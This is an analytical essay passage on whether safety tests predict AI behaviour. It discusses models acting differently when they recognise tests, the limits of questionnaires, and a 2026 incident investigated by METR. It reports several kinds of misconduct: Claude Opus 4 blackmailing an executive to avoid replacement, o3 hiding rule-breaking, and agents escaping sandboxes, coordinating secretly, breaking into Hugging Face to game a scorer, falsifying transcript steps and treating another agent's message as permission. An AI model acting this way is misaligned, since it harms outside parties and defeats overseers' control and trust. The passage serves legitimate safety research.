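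A model's ability to recognise a test matters for a forecast only if the model then acts differently. In experiments Anthropic published in June 2025, Claude Opus 4 managed the email of a fictional company and discovered that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. The researchers told the model to consider in its reasoning whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test.

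If these rates were typical, and a model recognised 90% of tests but mistook 5% of real situations for tests, testers would see blackmail in about 11% of runs and users would see it in about 53%. The rates are not typical, because the researchers built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement. The comparison also doesn't prove that the model's belief about whether it was being tested caused the difference. The model classified its own runs as tests or real, and whatever led it toward blackmail in some runs may also have led it to call them real.

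In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported better evidence that recognising a test causes a model to behave differently. They trained OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding that it had broken a rule, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed this recognition from the model's written reasoning, and less common when they added it. Some of the improvement therefore came from the model recognising the tests. OpenAI has since said that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

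Developers have also begun to look for this awareness inside their models. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic's researchers found activation patterns associated with recognising artificial scenarios. When they suppressed these patterns, misaligned behaviour became more frequent in some tests. Internal evidence can reveal what the transcripts miss, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. But researchers can suppress only the representations they have found, and altering activations puts the network in an unfamiliar state. The result is a useful warning about how much a good score depends on the model recognising the test, and a rough guide to its behaviour in real use.

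Carlsmith's condition that a system must not be faking its good behaviour is hard to check, because a system that was faking would behave best in the tests it recognised. Replaying earlier models' conversations with a new model reduces this problem for ordinary conversations, but nobody can replay a real opportunity to seize power, since no earlier model has had one.

### Questions about conduct

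Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do, without observing what it does. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that such tests lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what they are meant to measure. Similarly, psychologists consider an extraversion questionnaire valid only if people who score high on it also behave in a more extraverted way.

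Their objection concerns the step from a language model to an agent, which is the same model inside software that feeds it information and carries out its decisions. They compare two versions of one situation. In the questionnaire, the model reads a short text saying that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it will. An agent in the same situation would instead receive a stream of messages about lunch, a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade, a fire-safety policy and a list of files. It would have to work out for itself that the upgrade meant its replacement and that there was a decision to make, and it could do anything one can do with a computer.

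Questionnaires and real use differ in what the model receives, what it can do, how its surroundings respond and how it processes all this internally. Predicting behaviour from a questionnaire also assumes that the model can and will report accurately what it would do, which the questionnaire does not test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and regard the question as open. They criticise questionnaires only as evidence of how models behave in use, so a questionnaire may still be a good test of whether a model knows what people consider right.

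Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the answers in their multiple-choice experiment might not match behaviour in open-ended tasks. Their forecasts were accurate, but they only predicted answers to more questions of the same sort. A larger sample or a better statistical method would not make them forecasts of what an agent does. Finding out whether the answers match behaviour requires testing the same model in both settings, which takes a lot of work because someone has to build the open-ended tasks.

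### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around these restrictions, communicated with one another, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

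OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI agents, and a researcher from Redwood Research to carry out an independent investigation. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

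According to METR, most of the attack seems to have been an attempt to learn how an automated scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But the instructions required them to exploit one particular flaw each, and they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail anyone who had got the answer another way. Early reports gave a simpler motive, such as Fortune (2026), which wrote in July that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

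There was no such check. OpenAI's scorer looked only at the answer, so the agents could have submitted what they already had and received full marks. A forecaster who knew that the agents wanted a high score and how the scorer worked would have expected them to submit their answers and stop. The forecaster would also have needed to know what the agents wrongly believed about the scorer, and could not have learned that from their test scores. Bellot and colleagues' theorems describe this problem, in which two agents with the same goal act differently because they have different models of the world.

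Wanting a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did either. Some ran experiments that would almost certainly ruin their own task because the results might help the others. Many of these agents had concluded that their own attempt had already failed, so they had little to lose, and at least one withdrew because it judged the risk to its own task too high. Still, METR found that agents often helped one another without any benefit to themselves. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack joined in. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused, and one of them called it "clearly unethical".

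Many of these agents reasoned that they should not break into another company's systems during a test, so they might well have given the same answer on a questionnaire. In one case, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and the first agent treated this as permission.

### Whether earlier tests had foreseen it

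Before the Hugging Face breach, nobody turned the available evidence into a forecast. One agent left a note for others during training in mid-May, and later that month an OpenAI team observed activity on a message board and forbidden internet access. The managers who responded to a security alert in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

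OpenAI later reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had both become more frequent over the run. Training had rewarded some of the probing. A forecaster who knew of these trends could reasonably have predicted more of both behaviours in the July tests, although predicting an attack on another company would have been a much bigger step. OpenAI found the trends with monitoring software that it had improved after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

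Tests of the released product would have given a misleading answer. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises computer systems during this kind of test. The rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers use. This strongly supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's claim that a model's behaviour depends on what surrounds it. The July tests ran without most of the safeguards that apply to customers because they were meant to find out what the models could do.

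Replayed conversations would not have helped much either, because they show how a model replies to users in familiar settings, whereas the July agents had spent days on a task that many of them could not complete. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. METR thinks impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat. Testers could have tested for this by giving isolated agents impossible tasks and watching whether they stopped. OpenAI now trains its models to report such tasks or stop safely.

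The number of agents also mattered. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. If each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one of 30,000 agents would do so is about 95%. Jones and colleagues add up risk in the same way, assuming that queries are independent. But once one agent had set up the board, every agent that found it was in a different situation, and hundreds then did things that few would have attempted alone. A forecast based on testing agents one at a time would have missed this even if its estimates of each agent's behaviour were correct.

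OpenAI believes that the communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents were allowed to work together. If so, the agents behaved like the game agent in Shah and colleagues' study that kept following a partner that led it astray, since in both cases cooperation had always been the right choice in training. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose, so this explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

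METR notes that agents from other companies have improvised message boards in other incidents, and cites a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's cybersecurity tests. These cases make it less likely that something peculiar to one research model caused the behaviour.

### What the investigators could and could not learn

Both accounts of the July incident rest on what the agents did and wrote, including their private reasoning, and not on their activations. That record was unusually rich and was enough to correct the first explanation of the motive, but it was partly unreliable. In at least 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had falsified steps so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. The falsified steps METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, and the agents' stated purpose was always to deceive the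 scorer, not people, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on AI agents to read most of them, and those agents made mistakes.

METR could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it. METR therefore had less access than the three teams that found a planted aim in Anthropic's audit. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is the question a forecaster would most like answered.

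According to The Decoder, METR thinks that a full investigation would need investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier cases. They might also remove parts of that data and retrain to see which parts matter. Most of this is behavioural evidence, but it is more demanding than a test score because it varies the situation and the training separately. Once investigators had reproduced the behaviour, they could also test how far the situation has to change before the agents stop, for instance by taking away the message board or making every task solvable.
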